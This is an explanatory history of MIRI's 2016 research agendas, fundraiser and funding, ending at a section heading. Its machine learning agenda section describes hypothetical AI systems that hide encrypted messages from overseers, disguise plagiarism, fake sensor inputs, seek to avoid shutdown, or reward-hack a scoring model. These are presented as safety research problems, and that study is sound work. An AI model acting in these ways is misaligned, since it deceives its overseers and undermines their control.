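# MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, its machine learning agenda and its move to shorter AI timelines

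## What was MIRI's strategy in 2016, and what did it announce?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of AI systems more capable than people. In 2016, under its executive director Nate Soares, it added a machine learning research programme to the mathematical one it had followed since 2014. It also replaced its two yearly fundraisers with a single larger one. Its senior staff later came to think that human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, and MIRI announced this in April 2017.

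In MIRI's writing, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans in general reasoning, rather than at one task such as chess. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its operators intend. Timelines are estimates of how long it will take to build AGI, usually given as a probability by a certain year. MIRI's public position on timelines in 2016 was very uncertain. Soares, writing for MIRI that October, put smarter-than-human AI anywhere from 15 to 150 years away.

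### From outreach to research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It first aimed to create a self-improving AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, as MIRI later recounted. From about 2006 to 2012 it put most of its effort into building communities concerned with catastrophic risk and good reasoning, and it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit.

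In early 2013 the institute took its present name, having handed the Summit to another organisation. That April MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics. It doubted that further outreach would add much, and research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing the same work with prestige MIRI could not match. Mathematics also appealed because academics could work on a clearly stated problem without first accepting MIRI's views about the future. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, for example, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. A year later, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) kept to this course with more confidence.

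At the start of 2015, MIRI's research staff consisted of Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein. Four full-time researchers joined that year: Patrick LaVictoire in March, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch in late summer, and Scott Garrabrant in December. Soares moved into management when he became director, so the research staff grew from three to six, according to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016). By September 2016 MIRI had seven technical staff, with two more researchers signed on to start later, and it hoped eventually to reach between 13 and 17 (MIRI 2016).

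MIRI continued its outreach. In an online question session in October (MIRI 2016), its research communications manager, Rob Bensinger, guessed that the staff spent about six hours on research for each hour of outreach. He thought the total amount of outreach was probably rising, but that more of it now consisted of talking to AI research groups.

### The agent foundations agenda

These people had joined MIRI to do an unusual kind of research. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that testing alone could never justify confidence in a smarter-than-human system, because the system might find plans its designers had never imagined. They said designers would also need to explain precisely what problem they wanted the system to solve and why it could be expected to solve it.

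Soares and Fallenstein explained the idea through chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution that searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards from the outcomes. The full tree is far too big to build, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical shortcut has to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent of Shannon's tree for general intelligence.

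Most of the agenda therefore concerns how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Its problems include how an agent can model a world that it is part of, how it should choose between actions, what it should believe about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and when it can trust the reasoning of an agent smarter than itself. Smaller parts cover how to keep a system safe when its objective is partly wrong (error tolerance) and how to state or learn the right objective (value specification). Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that few others were studying and on which work could start at once. They did not tie the choice to a date, and expected the results to help whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or a hundred.

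In 2015 Soares had set what he called a very ambitious benchmark for this work, a "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about any computable environment and acts to maximise its reward. The agent in Hutter's model is outside its environment, while a "naturalized" version would be a physical part of the world it reasons about.

The clearest example of what the agenda could produce is logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Standard probability theory is little help because it describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and so is certain of every theorem from the start. But mathematicians suspect that a conjecture is true long before they have a proof, and MIRI wanted a theory of how to do that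 well.

In 2015, MIRI's researchers had split the problem into two requirements. A good reasoner should respect logical relations. For example, if a program cannot output both a 3 and a 7, the probabilities of those two claims should sum to at most 1. It should also learn from statistical patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π it expects 3s and 8s equally often, even without a proof. MIRI had an algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible. Garrabrant found a way to meet both at once and published it with four co-authors on 12 September 2016.

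MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes a method that treats beliefs as prices. Each statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 50% on a given day, anyone can buy or sell shares of φ at 50 cents that day. The reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no trader can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a finite amount. The criterion covers only traders whose strategies a computer can run in polynomial time, which roughly means that the computing time does not grow too fast as the days go by.

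Suppose the reasoner kept pricing claims like "this very distant digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, for digits too hard to compute in time. If about one in ten of these digits is a 7, a trader could sell a share in every new claim and gain an average of 20 cents each time, with no limit on the total profit. To satisfy the criterion, the reasoner has to lower its price to about 10 cents before anyone has calculated the digits.

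The algorithm is computable but far too slow to be practical, and MIRI presented it as a theoretical result. In March 2017, MIRI (2017) called it possibly its most significant technical result to date. Soares had been more measured in the October 2016 question session, saying that the result had increased his confidence in MIRI's way of working but was one step towards understanding good reasoning and did not provide a tool for aligning an actual AI system.

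### The order of the announcements

MIRI set out its plans for 2016 in a series of posts. On 4 May, MIRI (2016) announced the machine learning programme, which would occupy Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch for at least a year. The full agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, followed on 27 July. In the post introducing it, *New paper* (2016), MIRI said it would give about half of its research time to this agenda and half to its 2014 agenda. It also renamed the 2014 agenda, previously called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, to make clear that it was one approach among several.

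Soares's strategy update came in early August. The fundraiser opened on 16 September, four days after the logical induction paper, and ran to the end of October. During the fundraiser, MIRI used the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with one's money and time, to make a longer case for its work, as announced in its *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016). The question session took place there on 12 October. MIRI missed its target and reviewed its position in November in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016). MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), dated 30 April 2017, was the first to state that its senior staff now thought shorter timelines more likely, with AlphaGo among the reasons.

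### The August priorities

MIRI (2016) ranked technical progress on its research problems as its top priority for 2016 and 2017, followed by expanding its team and then strengthening ties to other researchers. This continued its 2013 policy, since Soares wanted nearly everything else the organisation did to lead to more good alignment research, at MIRI or elsewhere.

Soares expected that year's work on the first priority to bring sizable progress on reasoning about mathematical uncertainty and modest progress in decision theory. He also hoped for some months of uninterrupted research, because writing up earlier results had taken much of the first half of the year. MIRI had recruited Abram Demski as a research fellow and Ryan Carey as an assistant research fellow, and it had hired administrators partly to free up Soares's time.

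The third priority rested on Soares's judgement that alignment was becoming "(relatively) mainstream". His best evidence was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research proposal about safety problems in machine learning systems. It came from researchers at Google and OpenAI, both leading AI laboratories, and the problems overlapped with MIRI's. Soares also pointed to work by Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, and his students on how machines might learn human values and accept correction. Finally, he cited the friendly reception that the press and Alphabet's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, gave a paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt, though MIRI had itself helped to support that paper.

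Soares thought MIRI was still needed even though more people were entering the field. MIRI worked on the long-term, poorly understood parts of the problem that fitted worst with academic and commercial incentives, and he thought these would be "almost entirely neglected" without it. He was judging his own organisation's importance, and was about to ask donors for money. He responded to the new interest in the field with workshops for academics and a machine learning agenda that might draw other researchers into alignment.

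MIRI had designed that agenda to help most if advanced AI came fairly soon and grew out of current techniques, while its older agenda made no assumption about when or how advanced AI would come. MIRI could prepare for early AGI without thinking it had become more likely, and Soares's August post mentions neither a change in MIRI's timelines nor AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March.

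### The hopeful scenario of September

Soares opened MIRI's fundraiser with a post describing one way things might go well. In the short term, a research community forms, identifies the problems and develops formal tools for them, while AI researchers come to treat long-term risk as a normal subject. In the medium term, a clearer picture of what smarter-than-human systems will look like helps their developers cooperate instead of racing each other.

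In the long term, the plan's first use of aligned AI would be in limited systems, just capable enough to help prevent AI accidents and misuse. These would require people to solve only a weak version of the alignment problem. Highly capable and autonomous systems would wait until the very long term, when science and institutions had matured and nobody needed to hurry. The limited systems resemble the "task-directed AI" of the new machine learning programme, meaning AI that carries out instructed tasks of limited scope.

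Soares called this a vague sketch of the more optimistic possibilities, and added that MIRI favoured research that would also be useful if things went worse. He gave no timeline for any stage. The plan involves so much waiting that it looks very different if AGI is 15 years away than if it is 150, and Soares noted that different timelines could call for very different policies.

### Had the strategy changed?

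In October, when a questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum assumed that MIRI's strategy had "changed dramatically", Soares, answering for MIRI (2016), said it had not. He saw the new programme as "a natural consequence of us bringing on new researchers" with their own views of the problem. He, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had drafted the first agenda when they were MIRI's only full-time researchers, and Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch had written up their own take once they arrived. The overall strategy, he wrote, was still to "do research that we think others won't do".

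The hiring dates support Soares's account, since all three had joined in 2015. But the new agenda was not purely the newcomers' work, since Yudkowsky was also a co-author and Taylor had thanked him and Paul Christiano, an outside collaborator, for many of its first ideas. Moving half of the research effort is also a large change, and in August Soares himself had called the split the biggest update to MIRI's research plans. His denial is more convincing if "strategy" means the broad policy of doing neglected research than if it means the staff's daily work.

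Besides hiring, he listed "some updates that we've all made in response to evidence" among the small changes behind the agenda, but he didn't say what the evidence was. Bensinger was a little more specific in the same session. He wrote that more money for advanced AI research shortens timelines, so MIRI was giving "incrementally more attention" to research that would be useful if AGI came soon.

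## What was the new machine learning agenda, and what came of it?

When MIRI announced the programme in May 2016, it asked what would follow if techniques like those used in machine learning at the time turned out to be enough to create AGI. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, had recently shown that fairly simple methods could be powerful and general. That autumn, MIRI told donors that it was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced systems unless researchers found approaches with a firmer theoretical basis than existing machine learning.

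The agenda also assumed a date for AGI, which the paper did not mention. In MIRI's October question session, Taylor explained that the agenda's designers had asked what research they would do if they knew that the technology for AGI would exist in about 20 years and would resemble deep learning. This was a planning assumption, not a forecast. The workshop slides for the talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), dated 6 August, had already included the premise that AGI "might" come that soon. In MIRI's written version of the talk, Taylor added that she was not confident in the premises but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

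Taylor's main reason for doing the work was that it was neglected. If AGI comes soon, people will have done less safety research by then, so work aimed at that case is scarcer. A questioner had asked why MIRI was moving into machine learning when it meant to do what the AI community would not. Taylor conceded that others might research some of these topics anyway, though perhaps significantly later. But she said that machine learning systems are concrete and so easier to think about, and that good early work would give later researchers something to build on. She also found it hard to think about alignment without considering how feedback might train a system to do good things.

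Bensinger's reasons were more about the state of the field. He thought that rising investment was shortening timelines, and that growing interest in long-term safety among researchers at OpenAI and Google made it more valuable to build relationships with them. The second reason is in slight tension with the argument from neglect, because if a topic appeals to machine learning researchers, they may take it up without MIRI's help.

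### Eight problems

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that improving a system can make it less likely to do what its designers want. For example, a program rewarded for its score in a video game may, once it is good enough, find a glitch that gives a huge score and stop playing the game normally. They therefore ruled out solutions that depend on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. They wanted guarantees that were extreme by the standards of the field, such as a guarantee that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

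The agenda describes its eight problems as belonging to value specification, error tolerance or both, but does not label each one. A chart in MIRI's July post on the agenda lists seven of them under error tolerance and the other, on goals about the outside world, with work on high reliability. Judged by their content, three problems are mainly about getting the objective right, three are mainly about limiting the damage from a wrong objective, and two are about both.

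### Getting the objective right

**Inductive ambiguity identification.** The research problem is to build a system that can detect when its training data fit more than one rule, and that asks a person only when it has to. Taylor and colleagues retold a parable in which the US army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It worked so well that its designers grew suspicious. They found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one. The network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones, a rule that fitted the training data as well as the intended one.

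The most promising existing approach was "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning. A KWIK learner keeps a set of hypotheses that have done well so far, each of which gives a probability that, say, a picture shows a Soviet tank. If the hypotheses agree to within a small margin, the learner answers. If they don't, it flags the picture as ambiguous and a person labels it. The tank hypothesis and the brightness hypothesis would disagree about a picture of an American tank in sunshine, and the person's label would count against the brightness hypothesis. Under the right conditions, the learner asks a limited number of questions and makes no critical errors.

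Those conditions are strict. Efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and one hypothesis in the set has to be correct. Otherwise all the survivors might agree on a wrong answer. Taylor tried to weaken this second requirement, as she explained in MIRI's text of her talk. She supposed that the system starts with a probability distribution Q over possible rules, which differs from an unknown "true" distribution P, and assumed only that for every rule f

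Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

If k is 10, for example, the system must assign at least 5% probability to a rule whose true probability is 50%. Her initial results suggested that a system that meets this condition could perform fairly well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings, such as learning from labelled examples that arrive one at a time.

**Robust human imitation.** Another way to avoid writing down human values is to have a system do what a trusted person would do after thinking about it. One method trains an imitator to fool a second system, which is trained to tell the imitator's answers from a human's. If the second system can judge grammar but not content, however, the imitator learns only to write grammatical answers. Taylor and colleagues wanted to know what such methods could guarantee. They also doubted that imitation would scale, because copying an engineer designing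 a new jet engine might require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than the engineering.

**Generalizable environmental goals.** Most machine learning systems pursue goals defined by their inputs, and inputs can be faked. Suppose a camera, a scale and a person with a button all report on whether there is a sandwich in the room. A printed photograph and a rock of the right weight might fool all three. Taylor and colleagues suggested comparing situations by the future observations they would lead to, since moving the camera would expose the photograph. But a system that plugged its inputs into a virtual reality it had built could fake those observations too. As a possible remedy, they proposed also considering the moments before the system entered the simulation, when it could still have checked for the sandwich, but they had not yet worked this out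 formally.

### Between the two

**Informed oversight.** People who train a system by rating what it does must be able to judge its actions. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that writes stories for a human to score. Even a system much less intelligent than the human could score well by plagiarising a novel and rewriting it enough to defeat a text search. The human could spot the copying with both books side by side, but would first have to find the right book. Being more intelligent than the system is therefore not enough, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

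In their starker example, a system draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in the least significant bits of each image, which would look random anyway. Without the recipient's private key, an overseer, however intelligent, has no effective way to tell these pictures from ones with no hidden message.

Christiano had suggested training the system to produce a report with each action. For a story, the report might list the works it borrows from, and the training would reward an informative report even when the report lowered the story's score. That handles plagiarism because the designers already know to ask about it, but nobody knew what kind of report would be open-ended enough to reveal an offence the designers had not thought of.

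**Conservative concepts.** A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and is told to make more may produce extremely tiny ones, which are cheap and still technically screwdrivers. If its concept is too narrow, it may accept only the 10,000 originals and refuse to make anything. The aim is a concept in between, so that the system makes fairly average screwdrivers. MIRI's July post compared this with ambiguity identification, using the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked. A robot that identifies ambiguity asks whether the cat counts as food, while one with conservative concepts assumes it doesn't.

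### Limiting the damage

**Impact measures** are meant to discourage harmful side effects, such as a robot stripping materials from the neighbours' houses to build a house for a homeless family. One proposal was to penalise any difference between the predicted state of the world and what would happen if the robot did nothing. But the family's better life is also a difference, so the robot could reduce its penalty by building the house and keeping the family out. Taylor and colleagues considered exempting effects caused by the finished house. The robot would then have no reason to keep the family out, but it also wouldn't be penalised if the house collapsed on them.

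**Averting instrumental incentives.** Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But rewarding it for shutting down on request gives it a reason to make people want to shut it down. A system that is unsure of its goal, and believes its operators know the right one, may defer to them. If it became confident in the wrong goal, however, the usual incentives would return at once.

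The aim of **mild optimisation** is a system that pursues its goal without trying too hard. A system that tries as hard as it can, if told to make only 1,000 paperclips, might spend every available resource on making sure that it had counted correctly. Having the system accept any plan that is good enough may not solve the problem. If it is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips and accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which also meets that standard.

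Taylor had proposed an alternative, the quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI announced in November 2015. It needs a base distribution over plans that people trust, such as the probability that a human would choose each plan. The quantilizer ranks the plans by its estimate of how well each would achieve the goal. It keeps the top-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, then picks one at random in proportion to its base probability.

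Suppose q is 0.01. The surviving plans used to share 1% of the probability and now share all of it, so each becomes 100 times as likely as before. If the base distribution produces a catastrophic plan once in 100,000 times, the worst case is that every catastrophic plan ranks in the top 1%. The risk is then

(1/100,000) × (1/0.01) = 1/1,000.

If the catastrophic plans all rank lower, the risk is zero. A system that always chose the highest-ranked plan would have no such limit on its risk, since it would choose a catastrophic plan whenever one ranked highest.

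This bound is attractive because nobody has to list or detect the possible catastrophes. On average, the quantilizer still gets a plan that it ranks above 99.5% of the base distribution. The approach also addresses the worry that a system looking for a merely adequate plan might build a ruthless maximiser to do the job. If people would almost never do this, the quantilizer will rarely do it either.

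The same arithmetic limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If a human would find a solution to some very hard problem only once in a million tries, the quantilizer will succeed at most once in 10,000. Lowering q raises both this limit and the risk, and at q = 0.00001 the bound on catastrophe in the example reaches 100% and offers no protection. Taylor and colleagues thought the main difficulty was finding a base distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% is still likely to solve the task.

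Quantilizers also behave poorly when they act repeatedly. A risk of 1 in 1,000 on each of 1,000 independent decisions gives about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, compared with about 1% for the base distribution.

### How it differed from the other agendas

Taylor and colleagues took several problems from the 2014 agent foundations agenda, including ambiguity identification. They left out its largest part, the general theory of how a reliable agent should reason, and assumed instead that their systems would learn from data and feedback.

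"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the proposal from researchers at Google and OpenAI, was closer in subject to MIRI's agenda. Its "robustness to distributional change" is technically much the same challenge as ambiguity identification, and its "negative side effects" correspond to impact measures. Christiano was one of its authors and had strongly influenced MIRI's problems of informed oversight and human imitation. But its aim was to find safety problems that could be studied by experiment in current systems, while Taylor and colleagues spent less time on extending existing research and more on surveying new directions.

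The two groups differed most clearly on human supervision. "Concrete Problems" covered how to train a system when human feedback is scarce, while MIRI wanted to know how to supervise a system that may be deceiving its overseer, even when feedback is plentiful. In 2016 researchers could run experiments on scarce feedback much more easily than on a capable and deceptive system. MIRI's choice fitted its policy of doing neglected work, but gave up some of the concreteness that Taylor had counted in the agenda's favour.

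### What came of it

In August, MIRI (2016) published Soares's predictions for the year, which included modest progress in error tolerance and value specification. He added that it was hard to say whether such a new programme would produce big breakthroughs. MIRI (2017) reported the results in its annual review the following March, and MIRI's April strategy post gave Soares's predictions for 2017. The grades, from lowest to highest, are limited, weak-to-modest, modest, modest-to-strong and sizable.

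| Research area | 2016 prediction | 2016 result | 2017 prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited | Limited |
| Value specification | Modest | Weak-to-modest | Limited |
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Sizable | Sizable | Weak-to-modest |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest | Modest |
| Reasoning about smarter agents | Limited | Modest-to-strong | Limited |

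MIRI gave these grades to its own work, based on the largest result in each area, not the number of results. Even so, only the two areas on which the new agenda concentrated fell short. The work MIRI listed under them was small in scale. It included posts by Taylor and Ryan Carey on online learning, and Taylor's analysis of how errors might spread through a group of people consulting one another.

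MIRI gave two explanations in the review: the investigations were still very preliminary, and staff had spent much of mid-to-late 2016 writing up results and proposals. Soares had already said in October that spending so much time on writing was probably a mistake. He thought the agenda and the logical induction paper were both important to get right, but that MIRI could have written less and done it faster.

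Lost time can explain only part of the shortfall. Logical induction also took a lot of work to write up, yet progress in the areas it belonged to matched or exceeded predictions. It did compete with the new agenda for people's time, since Taylor co-authored the paper and Critch gave talks on it at several universities. But in 2015, before the agenda existed, work on error tolerance had also fallen short of the modest progress predicted.

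The problems themselves were probably a larger obstacle, because it is hard to make theoretical progress on a problem before anyone can say what a solution would look like. Garrabrant's work on logical induction had produced a precise criterion that an algorithm either met or did not. Taylor and colleagues had no such criterion for several of their problems. They wrote that it was not yet clear how to measure optimisation, or what would count as a reasonable conservative concept. They also did not yet know what kind of guarantee to look for in informed oversight.

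In the March review, MIRI said it was not yet clear how tractable the agenda was. By April, Taylor was working with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, a new research fellow, on how some idealised learning methods might produce subagents with their own goals. MIRI considered this work closest to a topic in the older agenda. Soares's low predictions for 2017 covered only research that MIRI meant to publish, and they reflected both the hours it planned to spend and the difficulty of the problems.

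That December, MIRI (2017) placed most of the machine learning agenda under "robust delegation", one of four headings in its reorganised agent foundations programme. In its review of the year, MIRI (2018) confirmed that it had reduced its focus on the agenda because it found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It still considered the problems highly important and returned to them regularly. The researchers working on them had moved on to other projects "on good terms", and their departure was the main reason MIRI's 2017 spending differed from its budget.

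### Mild optimisation in 2025 and 2026

Developers of language models now face a practical version of the mild optimisation problem. In a common technique called best-of-N, a model generates N answers, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This is close to a quantilizer with q = 1/N. If the model would give a particular bad answer with probability p, best-of-N returns it with probability at most N × p.

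The scoring model is only a proxy for what people want. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that optimising harder for a proxy can improve the true result at first but makes it worse beyond a "hacking threshold". The paper proves that, for the methods it analyses, the true reward switches between rising and falling at most once as optimisation increases.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes improving best-of-N by changing the scores while keeping N the same. A scoring model may be accurate on typical answers but wrong about unusual ones, and a larger N produces more unusual ones. The method subtracts a penalty from each score that should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, so that a bad answer cannot win merely because the scoring model overrates it. This works only if the penalty reliably identifies unusual answers, including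 on tasks unlike those used to train it. The paper tests this by training the penalty on one set of mathematics problems and applying it to a different set and to tasks from other fields.

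## Why did the fundraiser fall short, and how did plans change?

MIRI missed its 2016 target mainly because many of its donors waited until the end of the year to give. MIRI could not be sure of this when the drive closed on 31 October, and for several weeks it had to consider that support might be falling and that it might need to hire more slowly.

### One drive instead of two

MIRI replaced its summer and winter fundraisers with a single autumn drive so that its staff would spend less of the year raising money. Pledges to give later in the year counted towards the total, and MIRI advised people who usually gave in December to pledge early.

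MIRI budgeted about $1.75 million for 2016, up from $950,000 in 2014, and expected to spend between $2 million and $2.2 million in 2017. At that rate, its reserves would last about 14 months with no new income.

The basic target was $750,000, which would let MIRI carry out its growth plans with some caution. With $1 million it could take more risks in hiring, though its runway might fall below a year if it hired more people than expected. With $1.25 million it could grow faster than Soares expected without that danger. Reaching the higher targets would also make MIRI more confident about paying outside researchers to do early work on logical induction and the machine learning agenda.

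MIRI forecast that about four-fifths of its donations would arrive during the drive. This was optimistic, since its two drives in 2015 had brought in only about two-thirds of that year's donations, not counting grants.

Donations came in slowly, and MIRI had about $384,000 with four days left. The total nearly doubled in the final week. In November, MIRI announced that 247 donors had given $589,316, about $160,000 less than the basic target. In December it revised the total to $589,248 and the number of donors to 251, and the following March it put the total at $595,947. Even so, the fundraiser was MIRI's second-largest to date.

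### A grant with strong reservations

Ten days before the drive opened, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that counted risks from advanced AI among its main concerns. It was the largest grant MIRI had received. The grant and a recent $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist, were meant to help MIRI double its research team again. But MIRI told supporters that its growth plans still assumed other donors would give as generously as they had in 2015.

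Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the grant were unflattering. It found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it asked for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. All five belonged to the agent foundations agenda. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics divided four of the papers among them to review. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential and MIRI had not written it up, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

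Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how proof-checking software can reason about itself. The paper's reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

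The advisers strongly agreed that this research was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning. MIRI had designed its machine learning agenda for almost exactly that case, but had done too little work on the agenda for Open Philanthropy to review it thoroughly. Open Philanthropy saw the agenda as a possible improvement but doubted that MIRI had any special advantage there, since Taylor was the only staff member with much hands-on machine learning experience. Another complaint was that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put some mainstream researchers off the subject.

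The decision-makers thought they could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The highest amount, given for two years, would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. They chose $500,000 because it best signalled their view that MIRI had substantial value but had not earned full funding. In MIRI's favour, they cited their uncertainty about their own assessment, MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, and the time its senior staff had spent on the review. They saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year, but expected to stop funding MIRI within two or three years if the case for its research did not improve.

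### Lewis's objection

In October, while the drive was still running, Gregory Lewis argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the review should trouble anyone thinking of funding MIRI. He had called parts of the review damning in an earlier comment, which Bensinger had answered. Bensinger said that MIRI was submitting the logical induction paper to journals, and that working outside universities let it do useful research that academia did not reward. He also pointed out that MIRI had sent Open Philanthropy one paper written for academic readers, which Open Philanthropy had chosen not to review.

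Lewis thought this understated the criticism. He could tolerate doubts about MIRI's choice of problems, because a field so poorly understood benefits from a variety of approaches. He worried more that the work itself was not very good. He considered the comparison with a graduate student harsh, since Open Philanthropy had seen only a selection of MIRI's research. But Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Lewis struggled to imagine a fairer review. If they remained unconvinced, he did not see what justified an organisation spending $2 million a year.

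In the longer reply, Soares conceded that two of the reviewed papers contained fairly easy results and that the proof in one had taken less than a week. He had warned Open Philanthropy beforehand that he saw only an 8% chance of outside reviewers calling that paper good on its own. He thought the achievement was noticing a conflict between two approaches, which logical induction later resolved. He also blamed himself for explaining MIRI's reasoning badly to Dewey.

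Lewis was not persuaded, and wrote that explaining a bad review as a failure of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares's forecast shows that the reviews did not surprise him, but it is weak evidence that the research was good, because someone who knew the work was poor would have made the same forecast. Soares accepted that risk-averse donors were right to wait for clearer results.

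### Had donors waited, or left?

When the drive ended, MIRI's best guess was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year. The drive had raised about as much as a recent summer fundraiser, and early data weakly suggested that people who usually gave in winter were holding off. The other possibility was a significant decline in support. Soares had said during the drive that a few regular donors were giving less than usual. He also worried that some people might expect Open Philanthropy to cover MIRI's needs, or take something Open Philanthropy had done as a signal to give less. Lewis suspected that the critical review had made donors less enthusiastic.

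By 22 December, donors had closed the gap without a second fundraiser. In its annual review, MIRI reported that it received about $430,000 that December, more than in December 2014 or December 2015, when it ran winter fundraisers. Its forecast had implied that a year with a fundraiser of this size would bring in only about $150,000 in other donations.

Some of these December donors may not have always meant to give. MIRI had spent the intervening weeks asking for help, and several people had publicly recommended it. They included Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who had carried out Open Philanthropy's investigation and now listed MIRI among their suggestions for individual donors. Open Philanthropy described such suggestions as "reasonably strong options", not outright recommendations. One first-time donor wrote on the forum that they somewhat agreed with the critical review, but thought better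 of MIRI's work than Open Philanthropy did and believed MIRI's approach was improving.

MIRI's donor records are better evidence. It kept 89% of its 2015 donors' support in dollar terms, compared with an average of 46% across a sample of American charities. Only 45% of individual donors returned, which is about normal, so those who stopped giving had mostly given small amounts. MIRI also compared different parts of the year and concluded that the last-minute donations came from existing donors who had waited, rather than from new ones.

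The annual totals give little support to the idea that the grant drove other donors away. MIRI raised $2,285,200 in 2016, 44% more than the $1,584,109 it raised in 2015. Without the Open Philanthropy grant, the 2016 total is $1,785,200, which is 13% higher than in 2015 and within MIRI's forecast of $1.6 million to $2 million for its other income. Without Borgeson's $300,000 as well, it is $1,485,200, about 6% below 2015, though this comparison is a little unfair because it still counts the large gifts from 2015. Some donors may well have cut back because of the grant or the review, but if so, others roughly made up for them.

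### The cost of not knowing

In November MIRI had more promising candidates for three-month research trials than it could afford. It estimated that each extra $75,000 a year would probably let it try out one more researcher over the next 18 months, up to three to five trials. It also hoped that closing the funding gap would free senior staff from fundraising and allow more ambitious outreach.

MIRI's larger concern was whether its income was dependable. If donors made up the shortfall by the end of the year, it could expect fairly steady support and use new donations to hire researchers quickly. Otherwise, it would have to build up bigger reserves before expanding the team much. MIRI asked supporters to spread the word in its *November 2016 Newsletter* (2016), since it had no official year-end drive planned.

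The single drive may have saved staff time, but it left MIRI unsure of its income while it was planning the next year's hiring. MIRI had taken in $1.73 million by 11 November and received over half a million more by the end of December. After donors closed the gap, Soares said he would plan for more staff growth, although MIRI still could not pay for every trial it wanted.

The following March, MIRI had seven research fellows and assistant fellows and expected to have ten fellows within three or four months. It postponed hiring a specialist in type theory, a branch of mathematical logic, to concentrate on its core team. Over 2017 it hired Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton, among others. It also trained software engineers over the summer and hired one of them. The team grew less than MIRI had budgeted for because some staff left, including the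 machine learning agenda's researchers.

MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017, within the range it had given before the 2016 fundraiser began. The shortfall therefore seems to have had little lasting effect on its growth. By the end of 2017, MIRI had far more money than it could quickly spend.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $1,584,109 | $2,285,200 | $5,849,500 |
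| Total without Open Philanthropy's general grants | $1,584,109 | $1,785,200 | about $4.6 million |
| Spending | $1.65 million | about $1.73 million | just under $2.1 million |

### The renewal and the bets

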